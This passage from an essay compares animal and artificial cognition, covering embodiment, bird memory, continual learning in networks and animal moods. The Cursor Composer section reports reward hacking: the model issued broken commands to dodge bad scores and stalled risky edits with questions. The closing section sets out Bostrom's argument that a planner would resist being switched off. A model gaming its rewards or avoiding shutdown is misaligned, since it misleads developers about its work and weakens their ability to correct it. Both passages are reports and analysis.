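But this wasn't a controlled experiment. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than images, and GPT-3.5 already scored 0.90 for pleasantness, which left little room to improve on that non-visual feature. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, does about as well as GPT-4. DeepSeek trained that model on text alone, so better training on text may achieve much of what they credit to images. The OpenAI ratings date from mid-2023, and current models may do better.

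### Colour without sight

People who have been blind from birth show how much language can convey about a missing sense. The philosopher John Locke thought a blind person could learn that marigolds are "yellow" without understanding what colour is. Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University tested this by comparing people blind from birth with sighted people. Both groups understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why, according to the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021). Blind people also made inferences similar to sighted people's about objects that were new to them, based only on what kind of thing each was, according to Barratt's summary for the British Psychological Society. Bedny concluded that conversation is better at teaching people how colour works than which things are which colour.

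*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (Speed, Poort and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same task as Xu's group. In it, 17 people who had been blind since birth or early childhood and 17 sighted people rated, from 0 to 5, how much people experience each of 100 things through each of six senses. The blind participants' ratings averaged 4.09 for vision and 3.35 for touch, compared with 4.36 and 2.74 for the sighted participants. The difference in vision was small enough to be chance. Blind people had apparently learned from others how much sight matters, while their own experience made touch more important in their concepts. But with so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in vision, and similar averages don't show that the two groups agreed about each word.

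Language seems to convey the general structure of what a sense perceives better than the details. Speed and colleagues cite earlier findings that blind people know orange is more like yellow than green, but don't use colour to group fruit and vegetables. In another study, both blind and sighted people judged elephants to be larger than bears, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age share the odd intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

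Research on blind people is only a partial guide to language models, because blind people lack one sense and a model trained on text lacks all of them. A blind person can connect what others say about a banana's colour to a fruit they have handled. They also have a brain that evolved in ancestors who could see, but a model is trained on far more words than anyone hears in a lifetime. This research therefore shows that a particular sense isn't necessary for understanding what it detects, but it can't show what happens when every sense is missing.

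### Theorems before towels

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was far easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests or at draughts than to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is so recent that people still find it hard. On this account, a skill can feel easy to us because evolution has refined it, yet be hard for engineers to reproduce.

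His observation still held in 2026, even though language models were by then proving major theorems. In March, the Italian newspaper Il Post presented folding laundry as something robots just can't do (*Una cosa che i robot proprio non sanno fare*, 2026). In December, Popular Science reported as news that they could fold a towel (DeGeurin, *Robots are finally folding towels*, 2026). Both headlines exaggerate a little, because a robot at the University of California, Berkeley had folded towels in 2010, although it took more than 20 minutes per towel.

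The gap between language models and the sensed world is getting smaller. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces recent progress to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google took a model already trained on text and images and trained it to produce robot movements directly. RT-2 writes each movement as eight numbers, which encode how far to shift and turn the gripper, how wide to open it and whether the task is finished. It produces these numbers the same way it produces words, so what it learned from the web about, say, rubbish can help it decide what to throw away.

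Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that a model introduced in July 2026 controls a whole humanoid robot and can walk it across a room to tidy up, though "dexterity still lags". Google announced a successor in November, which Parada (2026) presents in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as an advance in dexterity and reliability. Such announcements call for some caution. Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, and that no robot is available to the public in the way ChatGPT is.

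The gap is better established than Moravec's explanation for it. Legs are far older than hands, so on his account walking should be harder to build than folding. Yet robots that run and do backflips are more impressive than robots that handle cloth. The supply of training data may explain this better. Engineers can train a robot to walk in simulation, where it can fall over millions of times at little expense, but cloth is hard to simulate. There is also no collection of movement data comparable to the text on the web, where people have written down their proofs but hardly ever what their fingers do with a towel. Recording robots for 10,000 hours, at ten movements a second and eight numbers per movement, would produce about 2.9 billion numbers. A language model that trains on 15 trillion tokens gets about 5,000 times as much data.

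If data is the main obstacle, slow progress in robotics is weak evidence about whether reasoning needs a body. It does show that networks can acquire abilities in a different order from animals, which evolved movement and sight long before planning.

### Does thinking need a body?

Comparing animals can't settle whether complex cognition requires a body, because every animal has one. Clams and crocodiles have bodies, so a body alone is clearly not enough. The best evidence on whether one is necessary comes from language models, which plan long software jobs and apply abstract rules to new problems after training mostly on text. Their success at these tasks counts heavily against the idea that every thinking system needs its own body.

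Those who think complex cognition requires a body can defend a weaker claim, that it depends on someone's body, though not necessarily the system's own. Language models learned from people who had handled tools and bumped into furniture, and nobody has trained a network to a similar level without such help. This weaker claim may be true, but it concerns how hard complex cognition is to reach, not whether a system needs a body to have it.

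Defenders could also say that a model hasn't really passed the animal tests. A New Caledonian crow that gets food with a stick has to work out what to do and then do it with its beak, and the test measures both. A language model can describe the right sequence of tools, but a robot following that description might still drop the stick. It seems reasonable to call working out the steps cognition and carrying them out dexterity, but the two may not be so separate in a crow, because it can discover how a stick behaves while using it.

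The case that animal-like concepts need a body is stronger. Models resemble people least in what they know about movement, and blind people's concepts give more weight to touch. Crows and apes develop similar ideas about hidden objects, for example, even though their bodies are very different. But both learn about objects by moving around them and picking them up, which could be why their ideas are similar. If so, the similarity gives little reason to expect the same ideas in a network that has never moved anything.

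High scores on Xu's ratings wouldn't fully show what a language model knows about the sensed world, because the ratings measure how well a model predicts what people say. A model trained on text learns about twigs from people, who hold them in their hands. The text includes what a crow knows about how a twig bends in its beak only to the extent that people have learned it by watching crows.

### Tools, simulated worlds and cameras

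Many AI systems are no longer readers only, and their defenders can fairly say that they are partly embodied. Bermejo and colleagues suggest treating activity as a matter of degree, with separate questions about whether an animal starts an action, controls it and monitors the result. The same questions apply to artificial networks:

| | Starts and controls actions | Monitors the results |
|---|---|---|
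| Walking kitten | Yes | By sight and through its body |
| Carried kitten | No | Has no results of its own to monitor |
| Network trained on text or video | No | Has no results of its own to monitor |
| Language model that writes and runs programs | Yes | As text |
| Agent in a simulated world | Yes | As images or measurements |
| Robot controlled by a network | Yes | Through cameras and joint sensors |

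A model that runs a program, reads the error message and changes the code has the kind of loop that Held thought essential, although its world consists of files and messages. Simulated worlds add space and moving objects. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* page links to SIMA 2, a system that plays and learns in virtual three-dimensional worlds. These loops answer most of the remaining argument that complex cognition needs a body, because they let a system try something and detect its mistakes.

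Cameras alone do less, because a network that learns from video is in the position of the carried kitten: the picture changes, but never because of anything the network did. The kittens with the toy cars suggest that watching can still teach a good deal, including depth perception. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that attaching a language model to a robot changes little if a separate program handles the movement. They see more promise in recent robot models that train on images, joint positions and movements together, because training then preserves internal states that help the robot succeed.

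How animal-like a system's concepts are depends partly on which parts of a body it has. A simulated stick can have a shape and a position but no texture or smell, and a robot has no hunger to make food interesting. Xu's ratings could help measure how much each part contributes. Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same text and images, and also train the second on robot movements. If bodily experience is what the text-trained models lacked, the second copy should improve most on the five motor features, and especially on the hand and arm if the robot has only an arm.

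## Food-caching birds and networks with fixed weights

The network that controls a robot usually has the same weights after a cup slips from the robot's gripper as it had before, even if the robot's cameras recorded the slip. Engineers train the weights before releasing the network and don't change them until the next version. An animal's brain, by contrast, has lifelong plasticity, meaning that experience keeps changing the connections between its neurons for as long as it lives. Birds that store food are good subjects for studying this plasticity because they hide thousands of items and have to learn each hiding place from a single event.

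### What, where and when

In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested what scrub jays, North American members of the crow family, remember about the food they hide. The jays prefer wax worms to peanuts, but worms rot and peanuts don't. Each jay hid one food in half of a sand-filled ice-cube tray and, 120 hours later, the other food in the other half. Four hours after that, it could search the whole tray. The worms were either 4 hours old and fresh or 124 hours old and rotten, and over several rounds the jays learned the difference. For the final test, Clayton and Dickinson removed all the food and replaced the sand, so the birds couldn't use sight or smell to decide where to search.

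After 4 hours, 80 per cent of these jays looked for worms first. After 124 hours, all of them looked for peanuts first. Jays in a second group had never found a rotten worm, because the researchers had always swapped in fresh ones. These jays looked for worms first after both delays. The first group had therefore combined what they had hidden with where and how long ago, rather than simply forgetting worms faster than peanuts. Clayton and Dickinson called this "episodic-like" memory, because behaviour can't show whether a jay relives the event as a person might.

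The original analysis included only 17 birds, and a later repeat was smaller. *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025) added two trays in which the birds had hidden nothing. With only two trays to search, a jay that avoids the worms ends up at the nuts whether or not it remembers them. Four of the 11 jays completed both tests. After 4 hours, all four went to the worm tray first, which would happen by chance once in 256 times. After 76 hours, only one went to the nut tray first, the number expected by chance, although the nut tray received the most searches overall. Most of the differences weren't statistically significant, so the repeat gives the original result only weak support.

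According to *Why might animals remember?*, jays can also revise their predictions about buried food when they find that other items of the same kind have decayed at an unexpected rate. Smulders, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity, and not Recollection, when remembering cache locations*, report that memories of caches can last four to six weeks or more in titmice and chickadees, small birds that aren't closely related to jays.

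### A pattern for each seed

In *Barcoding of episodic memories in the hippocampus of a food-caching bird*, Chettih, Mackevicius and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in the hippocampus of chickadees as they hid seeds. Both birds and mammals need this brain region to remember events. The arena was 76 centimetres square and had 128 hiding places under rubber flaps. More than half the neurons were place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular place.

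When a chickadee hid a seed, most excitatory neurons went quiet. A typical one fired above its average rate during only 7 per cent of caches, but during those caches it often fired some of its strongest bursts. Each cache had its own combination of active neurons, which Chettih and colleagues call a barcode. Barcodes for sites 5 centimetres apart were no more alike than those for distant sites. Even at a single site, the barcode changed as the bird hid more seeds there. When the bird came back for a seed, even 45 minutes later, the barcode for that cache reappeared. The place cells kept firing as before, so the bird could add a memory without changing its map of the arena.

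However, the barcode doesn't seem to guide the bird to the seed, because it returned only about a quarter of a second before the beak touched the flap. Smulders and Cheng (2025), in *What is the nature of cache memory in Parids?*, think this fits cued recall, in which seeing the site brings back the memory, better than free recall. They add that the arena may have hidden an earlier return, since a bird could see every site from anywhere in it, whereas wild marsh tits space their caches at least 2 metres apart.

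### How a brain keeps learning

For a pattern to return 45 minutes later, something in the brain must have kept a trace of it, most likely the synapses. Many synapses strengthen when the sending neuron fires while the receiving dendrite is already at a high voltage. Calcium then flows in through the NMDA receptors, and the cell responds by adding AMPA receptors to that synapse, so the next pulse has a larger effect. A smaller, slower flow of calcium can weaken the synapse. These changes happen during the animal's normal activity, without a separate training phase.

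Brains also revisit experiences during rest. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* describes sharp-wave ripples, bursts of fast activity in the hippocampus that last about a tenth of a second. In rats, place cells that fired together during exploration tend to fire together again in the sleep that follows, and *Neurophysiological Basis of Sleep’s Function on Memory and Cognition* adds that they do so in the same order. It also describes an experiment in which people learned the positions of images while smelling an odour. The participants remembered more if they were exposed to the same odour while they slept.

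Nearly all the early evidence of replay came from rodents, but *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats* found it in six resting fruit bats, whose neurons replayed flight paths much faster than the bats had flown them. Chickadees have ripples too, mostly when they sit still to eat and hardly ever while hiding a seed. It is less clear whether birds use ripples to store memories, as mammals do.

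In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus replays memories so that the neocortex can learn from old and new events mixed together. The hippocampus records single events quickly, while the neocortex changes slowly and extracts what many events have in common. Part of their evidence was that an artificial network trained on new material without the old mixed in can lose much of what it learned before.

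### Fresh worms, then rotten ones

An artificial network tends to lose old knowledge when it trains only on something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A single unit is enough to show how this happens. Suppose a unit predicts how good a food is from two inputs, x₁ for "worm" and x₂ for "fresh":

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A fresh worm should score 1 and a rotten worm 0. Both weights start at zero. The unit trains on fresh worms until it scores them correctly, then on rotten worms until it scores those correctly.

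| Training so far | w₁ | w₂ | Fresh worm | Rotten worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh worms | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Then rotten worms | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Then one more round of each | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Then many more rounds | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Learning about rotten worms lowers w₁, which the prediction for fresh worms also depends on, so the unit loses half of what it learned first. The weights in the last row fit both lessons, but the unit reaches them only if the old examples are repeated, and according to the 1995 theory, replay repeats them.

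Barcodes may also protect memories by giving each one a mostly separate set of neurons. If each cache activates 7 per cent of 1,000 neurons at random, two caches use 70 neurons each but share only about five. Changing the synapses of one group then hardly affects the other.

Language models still forget in this way. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When the training repeated each fact in the same words, the model could afterwards answer only 1 per cent of questions about the first 19. With 24 varied examples per fact, it could answer 46 per cent. But its score on a short test of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions fell from 81 to 62 per cent.

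The model hadn't entirely lost the forgotten facts. In the repeated-wording version, where the model failed every question about a fact, it still kept about 69 per cent of the increase in the original sentence's probability that training had produced. Over two-thirds of its wrong answers contained something from a later fact, so newer facts seem to have interfered with older ones. The facts were invented and mostly contradicted what the model knew, which may make them harder to keep than ordinary news.

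### Networks that stop learning

Besides forgetting what it has learned, a network can lose plasticity, which makes it worse at learning anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave networks a long series of equally difficult tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. Each task had 1,200 training pictures and 200 test pictures. On early tasks the networks got up to 88 per cent right. By the 2,000th task they did about as well as a network with no hidden layers, or worse.

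One cause is that units go dormant. If a unit turns negative totals into zero, and its total is negative for every input, it always outputs zero. Slightly changing its weights then doesn't change the error, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent can't revive the unit. Other units become near copies of one another.

The remedy that worked best, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training. The program keeps a running average of how much each unit contributes:

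contribution = |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

A unit with an output of 0.1 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.3 contributes 0.05. Every so often, the program picks the unit with the lowest average contribution and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the change doesn't disturb what the network already does, and it doesn't replace new units for a while, so they have time to become useful. In one experiment, this replaced about one unit per layer every 200 updates. Networks trained this way kept learning for thousands of tasks. A simpler method, penalising large weights, also helped a good deal.

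Dohare and colleagues conclude that loss of plasticity isn't intrinsic to artificial networks. They didn't test large language models, which would have cost too much, and they note that the problem may not appear over just a few tasks. The remedy doesn't by itself prevent forgetting. Animals aren't equally plastic throughout life either. A zebra finch learns its song in its first few months and hardly changes it afterwards.

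### Learning without changing the weights

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) states that providers update deployed language models centrally, every few weeks or months, not after each conversation. Yet a model can learn within a conversation. If a user writes that "dax" means red and "wug" means blue, the model can use both words right away.

It does this through attention, the part of a language model that lets each piece of text draw on earlier pieces. For each piece, the network calculates a query, which represents what would be useful to know, along with a key and a value, which represent what the piece offers. It compares the new query with every earlier key to get a score s, and divides its attention like this:

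share for piece i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

If the user now asks about "dax", the query might score 3 against the definition of "dax" and 0 against that of "wug". The first definition then gets a 95 per cent share and the second 5 per cent, so the network mostly passes on "red". The weights that produce the queries and keys have not changed. Pretraining has set them to carry out a general procedure for finding and using relevant information, and the conversation supplies new information for that procedure.

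Putting a fact in the prompt can work better than training it into the weights. O'Neill and colleagues asked questions that required using a fact, not just repeating it. The model got about 46 per cent right when earlier facts were in its weights, while the original model got 83 per cent right when a similar fact was in its prompt.

Models can also carry information from one session to the next by writing notes or searching stored documents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that learn from feedback this way with their weights frozen. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models play the same board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially, by almost as much as people did. Since these are released models, they probably improved by using what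 they had kept from earlier games, not by changing their weights.

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Buckman compares training to evolution and learning in context to an animal's learning within its lifetime. On this view, fixed weights are no stranger than a fixed genome. The comparison explains why training needs so much data while a trained model can pick up a new word from one sentence. But a jay retains what it learned this morning, while a model can use what it learned in context only as long as the information stays there. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that when a model improves an answer in response to a user's feedback, the improvement is lost once the feedback is no longer in the context.

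Notes only partly make up for this. An agent that reads and writes 200,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token context in five days, then have to shorten its records or search them. A search can miss the relevant note if the new problem looks different from the old one, though a chickadee that needs to see the hiding place may have a similar limitation. Some knowledge is also hard to write down. A note can record that a customer prefers short replies, but it could not replace the thousands of pictures from which a network learns to recognise a faulty weld.

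### New weights every five hours

Some developers already retrain models while people are using them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the software company Cursor updates Composer, its programming model. The company collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the result. If the tests go well, it releases the new version, as often as every five hours.

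Composer showed small but real gains in a comparison with the previous version. The share of its edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. But it also learned to exploit flaws in its rewards. The company had been discarding examples in which the model issued a broken command, so the model began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail and so avoided a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. The developers caught both problems and changed the rewards.

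An earlier model that suggests code as people type had an even shorter cycle of one and a half to two hours. Cursor reported that the retrained version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28 per cent more often.

Composer still doesn't learn the way a jay does. Its weights stay fixed between releases, and each release draws on the pooled experience of many users. *CLaaS* (2026) proposes a research system that learns more like an animal, updating an agent's weights from single attempts at tasks as they come up in deployment. Outside language models, Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, which introduced new product configurations during that time. Models that learned each new configuration while preserving what they had learned about older ones cut cost-related measures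 by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives.

### Why companies keep the weights fixed

If retraining every few hours is possible, most companies must have other reasons for not doing it. One is that safety reviews and test results apply to a particular set of weights, and a model whose weights change may no longer behave as the reviewers found. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning in deployment is "loss of certification", not GPU time. Users can also teach a system bad behaviour. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release, after people on Twitter had got it to post racist abuse.

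Giving each user a separately trained copy would limit the damage but take a great deal of storage. A model with 100 billion weights of 2 bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, so a million personal copies would take up 200 million gigabytes. The chips would also run less efficiently, because they could no longer fetch one set of weights to answer many users at once. Storing only each user's changes to the weights would take far less space.

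Keeping weights fixed is therefore largely a choice, but technical limits constrain it. Companies would have much more reason to let a model learn from a day's work overnight if it could do so without forgetting anything or getting worse at mathematics. O'Neill's results suggest that simple methods are still some way from achieving this. Mixing in old examples reduces forgetting, and Dohare's networks stayed plastic, so nothing in the evidence points to a permanent barrier. The difference from animals looks more like the result of caution and an unsolved engineering problem than a difference in kind.

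### One life or many copies

Lifelong plasticity doesn't seem necessary for reasoning. In 1953 surgeons removed much of the hippocampus of Henry Molaison, who had severe epilepsy. He could still hold a conversation and do well on intelligence tests, but he couldn't form lasting memories of new events. He resembled a language model in this respect, but his brain was still changing in ways that a deployed model's weights don't. With practice he got better at tracing a star in a mirror from one day to the next, though he didn't remember having done it before.

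Fixed weights weaken the comparison between brains and networks more. A jay's knowledge of worms depends on its own history, so no other jay has quite the same knowledge. Thousands of copies of a language model begin each conversation with identical weights and differ only in the text they receive. Most models now in use don't build up habits and expectations from their own experiences as animals do, though a model that keeps good notes comes closer.

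The animal evidence is also less varied than it looks. Birds and mammals inherited the hippocampus from their common ancestor, so the place cells of a chickadee and a rat didn't evolve independently. Octopuses are a better test because they have no hippocampus. The vertical lobe of their brain helps them form lasting memories, and its synapses also strengthen with use, largely without NMDA receptors. This is some reason to expect that any learner that has to survive in a changing world needs lasting changes of some kind, but little reason to expect it to need barcodes or sleep. Engineers who train networks to play video games have long stored past moves and mixed them with new ones. This serves much the same purpose as replay, and the program can do it while the game is still running.

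## Moods in crows, bees and octopuses, and whether emotion comes with cognition

A scrub jay that digs up a rotten worm learns something about worms, and it may also be disappointed. Every clever animal wants things such as food and safety, and many behave as if events put them in good or bad moods. The packaging claim is that artificial cognition will also come with motives and affect. Whether the animal evidence supports this claim depends on why cognition and affect occur together in animals.

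### Crows that have just used a tool

Animals can't report their moods, so researchers rely on a finding about people, which is that anxious or depressed people are more likely to take an ambiguous sign as a bad one. A judgement-bias test looks for the same tendency in animals:

1. The animal learns that one cue means something good and another means something worse.
2. It has an experience that might change its mood.
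3. It meets a cue halfway between the two. If it responds as it would to the good cue, it counts as optimistic, and if it responds as it would to the bad one, it counts as pessimistic.

McCoy, Schiestl and colleagues gave this test to 15 wild crows kept briefly in an aviary (*New Caledonian Crows Behave Optimistically after Using Tools*, 2019). A box held three cubes of meat when it was on one side of a table and a quarter of a cube when it was on the other. The crows took 3.8 seconds on average to reach the box on the good side and 25 seconds on the poor side. The researchers then put the box in the middle and measured how quickly the crows went to it.

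Before each test, a crow got the same amount of meat in one of four ways. It pulled a piece out of an apparatus with a stick, took a piece from the same apparatus with its beak, picked up four quarter-pieces from one spot, or collected them from around the aviary. The crows went to the middle box faster after using the stick than after using only their beaks. The data were about 29 times as probable if these two conditions differed as they were if the conditions didn't differ. Extra effort can't easily explain this, because the crows were slower after collecting food from four places than after finding it all in one.

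McCoy and colleagues conclude that crows enjoy using tools, or at least that tool use puts them in a better state than food alone does. But the researchers tested only one ambiguous box position, while many studies use three to check that animals treat the new cues as falling between the old ones. A fast approach also directly shows only that a crow wants what might be in the box. It takes a further inference to conclude that the crow liked what it had just been doing.

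### Shaken bees and sweetened bees

Honeybees pass a similar test. Bateson, Desire and colleagues (2011), in *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*, taught bees that one mixture of two odours meant sugar and that the reverse mixture meant bitter quinine or weaker sugar. They then shook 78 bees for a minute, to imitate a honey badger digging into the hive, and left 69 alone. The shaken bees were less likely to put out their tongues for the bad odour and for the new mixture closest to it, but responded to the good odour as often as the others.

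This could be pessimism, or shaking could have made the bees better at telling the odours apart, since they made fewer mistakes with the bad odour. Bateson and colleagues argue that it is inconsistent to accept this kind of bias as proof of anxiety in dogs or rats but reject it in bees, though they don't claim that bees have feelings.

Good events seem to have the opposite effect. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* (Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cwyn Solvi and colleagues gave bumblebees an unexpected drop of strong sugar solution. These bees then flew faster to a card of an in-between colour than bees that had received nothing, and they recovered faster from a simulated attack.

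However, sugar might make a bee keener to forage. Strang and Muth proposed another explanation in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*. A bee that has learned to avoid blue also tends to avoid similar colours, and an unexpected reward may narrow the range it avoids. The bee would then approach in-between colours more often without expecting anything better of them. When Strang and Muth trained bees in ways that made avoidance spread less to similar colours, the effect of the sugar disappeared.

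In *Physically stressed bees expect less reward*, Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024) made bees choose between two chambers, so that motivation alone couldn't explain the results. They trained 48 bumblebees to enter one chamber for strong sugar when a screen showed one colour, and the other for weaker sugar when it showed a second colour. They shook 16 of the bees, briefly trapped 16 under a sponge and left 16 alone. Then they showed the bees colours in between. Every bee made a choice, and the stressed bees chose the strong-sugar chamber less often.

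Their model makes the size of the effect easier to see. The colours are numbered from 1 (strong sugar) to 5 (weak sugar), and the chance that a bee makes the optimistic choice for colour C is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(B − C)/σ))

where B is the colour at which the bee is equally likely to go either way, and σ is the noise in its perception. They estimated σ at 0.56 for all the bees, and B at 3.38 for undisturbed bees and 2.55 for shaken ones. For the middle colour, an undisturbed bee therefore has a 66 per cent chance of choosing the strong-sugar chamber, and a shaken bee has a 31 per cent chance. To explain so large a shift by expectations alone, the model needs shaken bees to behave as if strong sugar were available only 6 per cent of the time. Procenko and colleagues found that surprisingly low. The person running the tests also knew which bees had been stressed.

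The trapped bees made more pessimistic choices than the undisturbed ones, but they also chose faster, so they could have seemed optimistic in a test that measured only speed. This weakens the result on crows, whose speed after using a tool might likewise reflect excitement rather than a good mood.

### An octopus avoids a room

The best evidence on whether affect extends to intelligent invertebrates comes from octopuses. In 2021 Robyn Crook tested them with a method that, according to Scientific American's *Octopus ‘Teachers’ Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain*, is common in pain research on mice and rats. Each octopus explored a tank with a striped chamber at one end and a spotted one at the other, and Crook noted which it preferred. The next day she injected dilute acid under the skin of one arm and shut the octopus in its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. When allowed to move freely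 hours later, it avoided that chamber. Octopuses injected with salt water kept their original preferences.

In a second experiment, octopuses received acid in the chamber they initially preferred, then lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, before spending 20 minutes in the other chamber. They later preferred that other chamber. Lidocaine had no such effect on octopuses that hadn't received acid. A reflex can't explain why an animal avoids a place hours after an injury, so many people took the results as evidence that octopuses suffer from pain and value relief.

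Schnell, Browning and colleagues point out in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs* that the second experiment lacked an important control group. No octopus received acid, then salt water instead of lidocaine, before being placed in the chamber it had liked less. Such an octopus might also have ended up preferring that chamber, because it was avoiding the place where the acid had hurt. Schnell and colleagues therefore have only medium confidence that octopuses value pain relief. The experiment in which scrub jays had only two trays to search had much the same problem.

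They still think the evidence that octopuses are sentient, or able to have feelings, is very strong. Octopuses meet seven of their eight criteria, which include having nerve pathways that carry injury signals to the brain and tending the injured spot. Crook's octopuses stripped away a patch of skin with their beaks where the acid had gone in. Not everyone accepts that learning to avoid harm shows felt pain. *Designing Brains for Pain* reports that an octopus without the upper part of its brain keeps accepting objects that give it electric shocks. Pain might arise in that part of the brain, or the octopus might have lost the ability to learn what to reject.

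### Why clever animals have moods

Mammals, crows and octopuses all seem to have some kind of affect. There are at least three possible reasons. Affect may have evolved again each time complex cognition did, or these lineages may all have inherited it from a simple common ancestor. Any agent that has to keep itself alive may also need affect.

The chemistry of these moods is some evidence that they were inherited from a common ancestor. After honeybees were shaken for a minute, the dopamine in their blood had fallen by about half and the serotonin by two-thirds. A drug that blocks dopamine removed the optimism that sugar had produced in Solvi's bumblebees. Crayfish that have received electric shocks avoid the bright arms of a maze, and Baciadonna and colleagues report that a drug for human anxiety restores their normal behaviour. *Non-mammalian models in behavioral neuroscience* suggests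 that certain serotonin receptors have kept a role in responses to unpleasant things across very different animals. According to Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, at least 30 families of neuropeptide signals go back to the common ancestor of vertebrates, insects and molluscs.

But animals can inherit the same chemicals and use them differently. In honeybees and crickets, octopamine signals reward and dopamine signals punishment, while fruit flies use dopamine for both. Baciadonna and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that these systems match across species. The clever lineages might have evolved separate kinds of affect from the same chemicals, much as octopuses and mammals evolved separate eyes from the same light-sensitive proteins.

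The argument from survival is that moods help an animal to act sensibly. Suppose a bee gains 1 unit of energy by visiting a good flower and loses 4 if the flower turns out to hide a predator. If 90 per cent of flowers like this one are safe, visiting gains 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 units on average. If an attack nearby means that only 70 per cent are safe, visiting loses 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. A bee that stays pessimistic for a while after an attack will do better than one that forgets it at once. It needs only a running record of how things have been going, such as

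new mood = old mood + 0.1 × (latest outcome − old mood)

A few lines of code could do this and pass a judgement-bias test, but hardly anyone would think the program felt anything. The survival argument is therefore a better explanation of why animals behave as if they had moods than of why moods would feel like something.

The three explanations predict different things and have different consequences for AI:

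| Explanation | What would support it | What it implies for networks |
|---|---|---|
| Affect evolved again with cognition | Clever animals have it and their simpler relatives don't | Cognition may bring affect with it |
| Clever animals inherited affect | Their simpler relatives have it too, with similar circuits and chemistry | Networks have no such inheritance |
| Staying alive requires affect | Agents with no shared ancestry or chemistry develop it | Only networks that must keep themselves going should have it |

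Only the explanation in the top row strongly supports packaging, and it fits the evidence worst. Shaken fruit flies also become pessimistic, and flies that have been stressed for a long time respond to antidepressants, but fruit flies aren't listed among the animals that plan. Sea slugs, which are molluscs like the octopus, respond to a cue for electric shock with a set of defensive behaviours that resembles fear in mammals. If animals that aren't especially clever have moods too, finding moods in crows is little evidence that cleverness produces them.

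Inheritance and survival are harder to tell apart as explanations, because the common ancestor also had to stay alive and may have evolved affect for that reason. Comb jellies might help, because they seem to lack serotonin and may have evolved their neurons separately. If they became pessimistic after an attack, that would be good evidence that animals need something like mood to stay alive, whatever their chemistry. Better tests of simple molluscs would also help. Schnell and colleagues found that nautiluses, shelled relatives of the octopus, meet only one of the eight criteria, but mainly because hardly anyone has tested them for the others.

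### Goals that any mind could have

Motives and affect could occur separately in a network even though they occur together in animals. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A chess program's ability to search through moves, for example, does not make it prefer winning. If developers reverse the sign of its reward, so that it scores a point for every loss, the same training will make it good at losing.

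Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise what is worth wanting and come to want it. Bostrom answered that a system could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever makes people care about moral facts. A more practical objection is that his thesis covers only what is possible. Training doesn't choose goals at random, so some combinations of intelligence and goals may be much more likely than others.

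Animals fit the thesis reasonably well. Octopuses and elephants are both clever, but octopuses sometimes eat one another, while elephants form friendships that last for decades. All clever animals do want to eat and to avoid injury, because natural selection removed those that didn't. These shared motives therefore reflect how the animals evolved, and don't show that planning requires them.

Bostrom also argued that some motives would appear anyway, as means to other ends. A system that is switched off can't achieve its goal, so almost any long-term goal gives a capable planner a reason to avoid being switched off. If that is right, a network could protect itself without anything like fear. The claim that motivation comes with cognition would then be partly true, but for a reason unrelated to how animals feel.

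### Would a trained network be kind?

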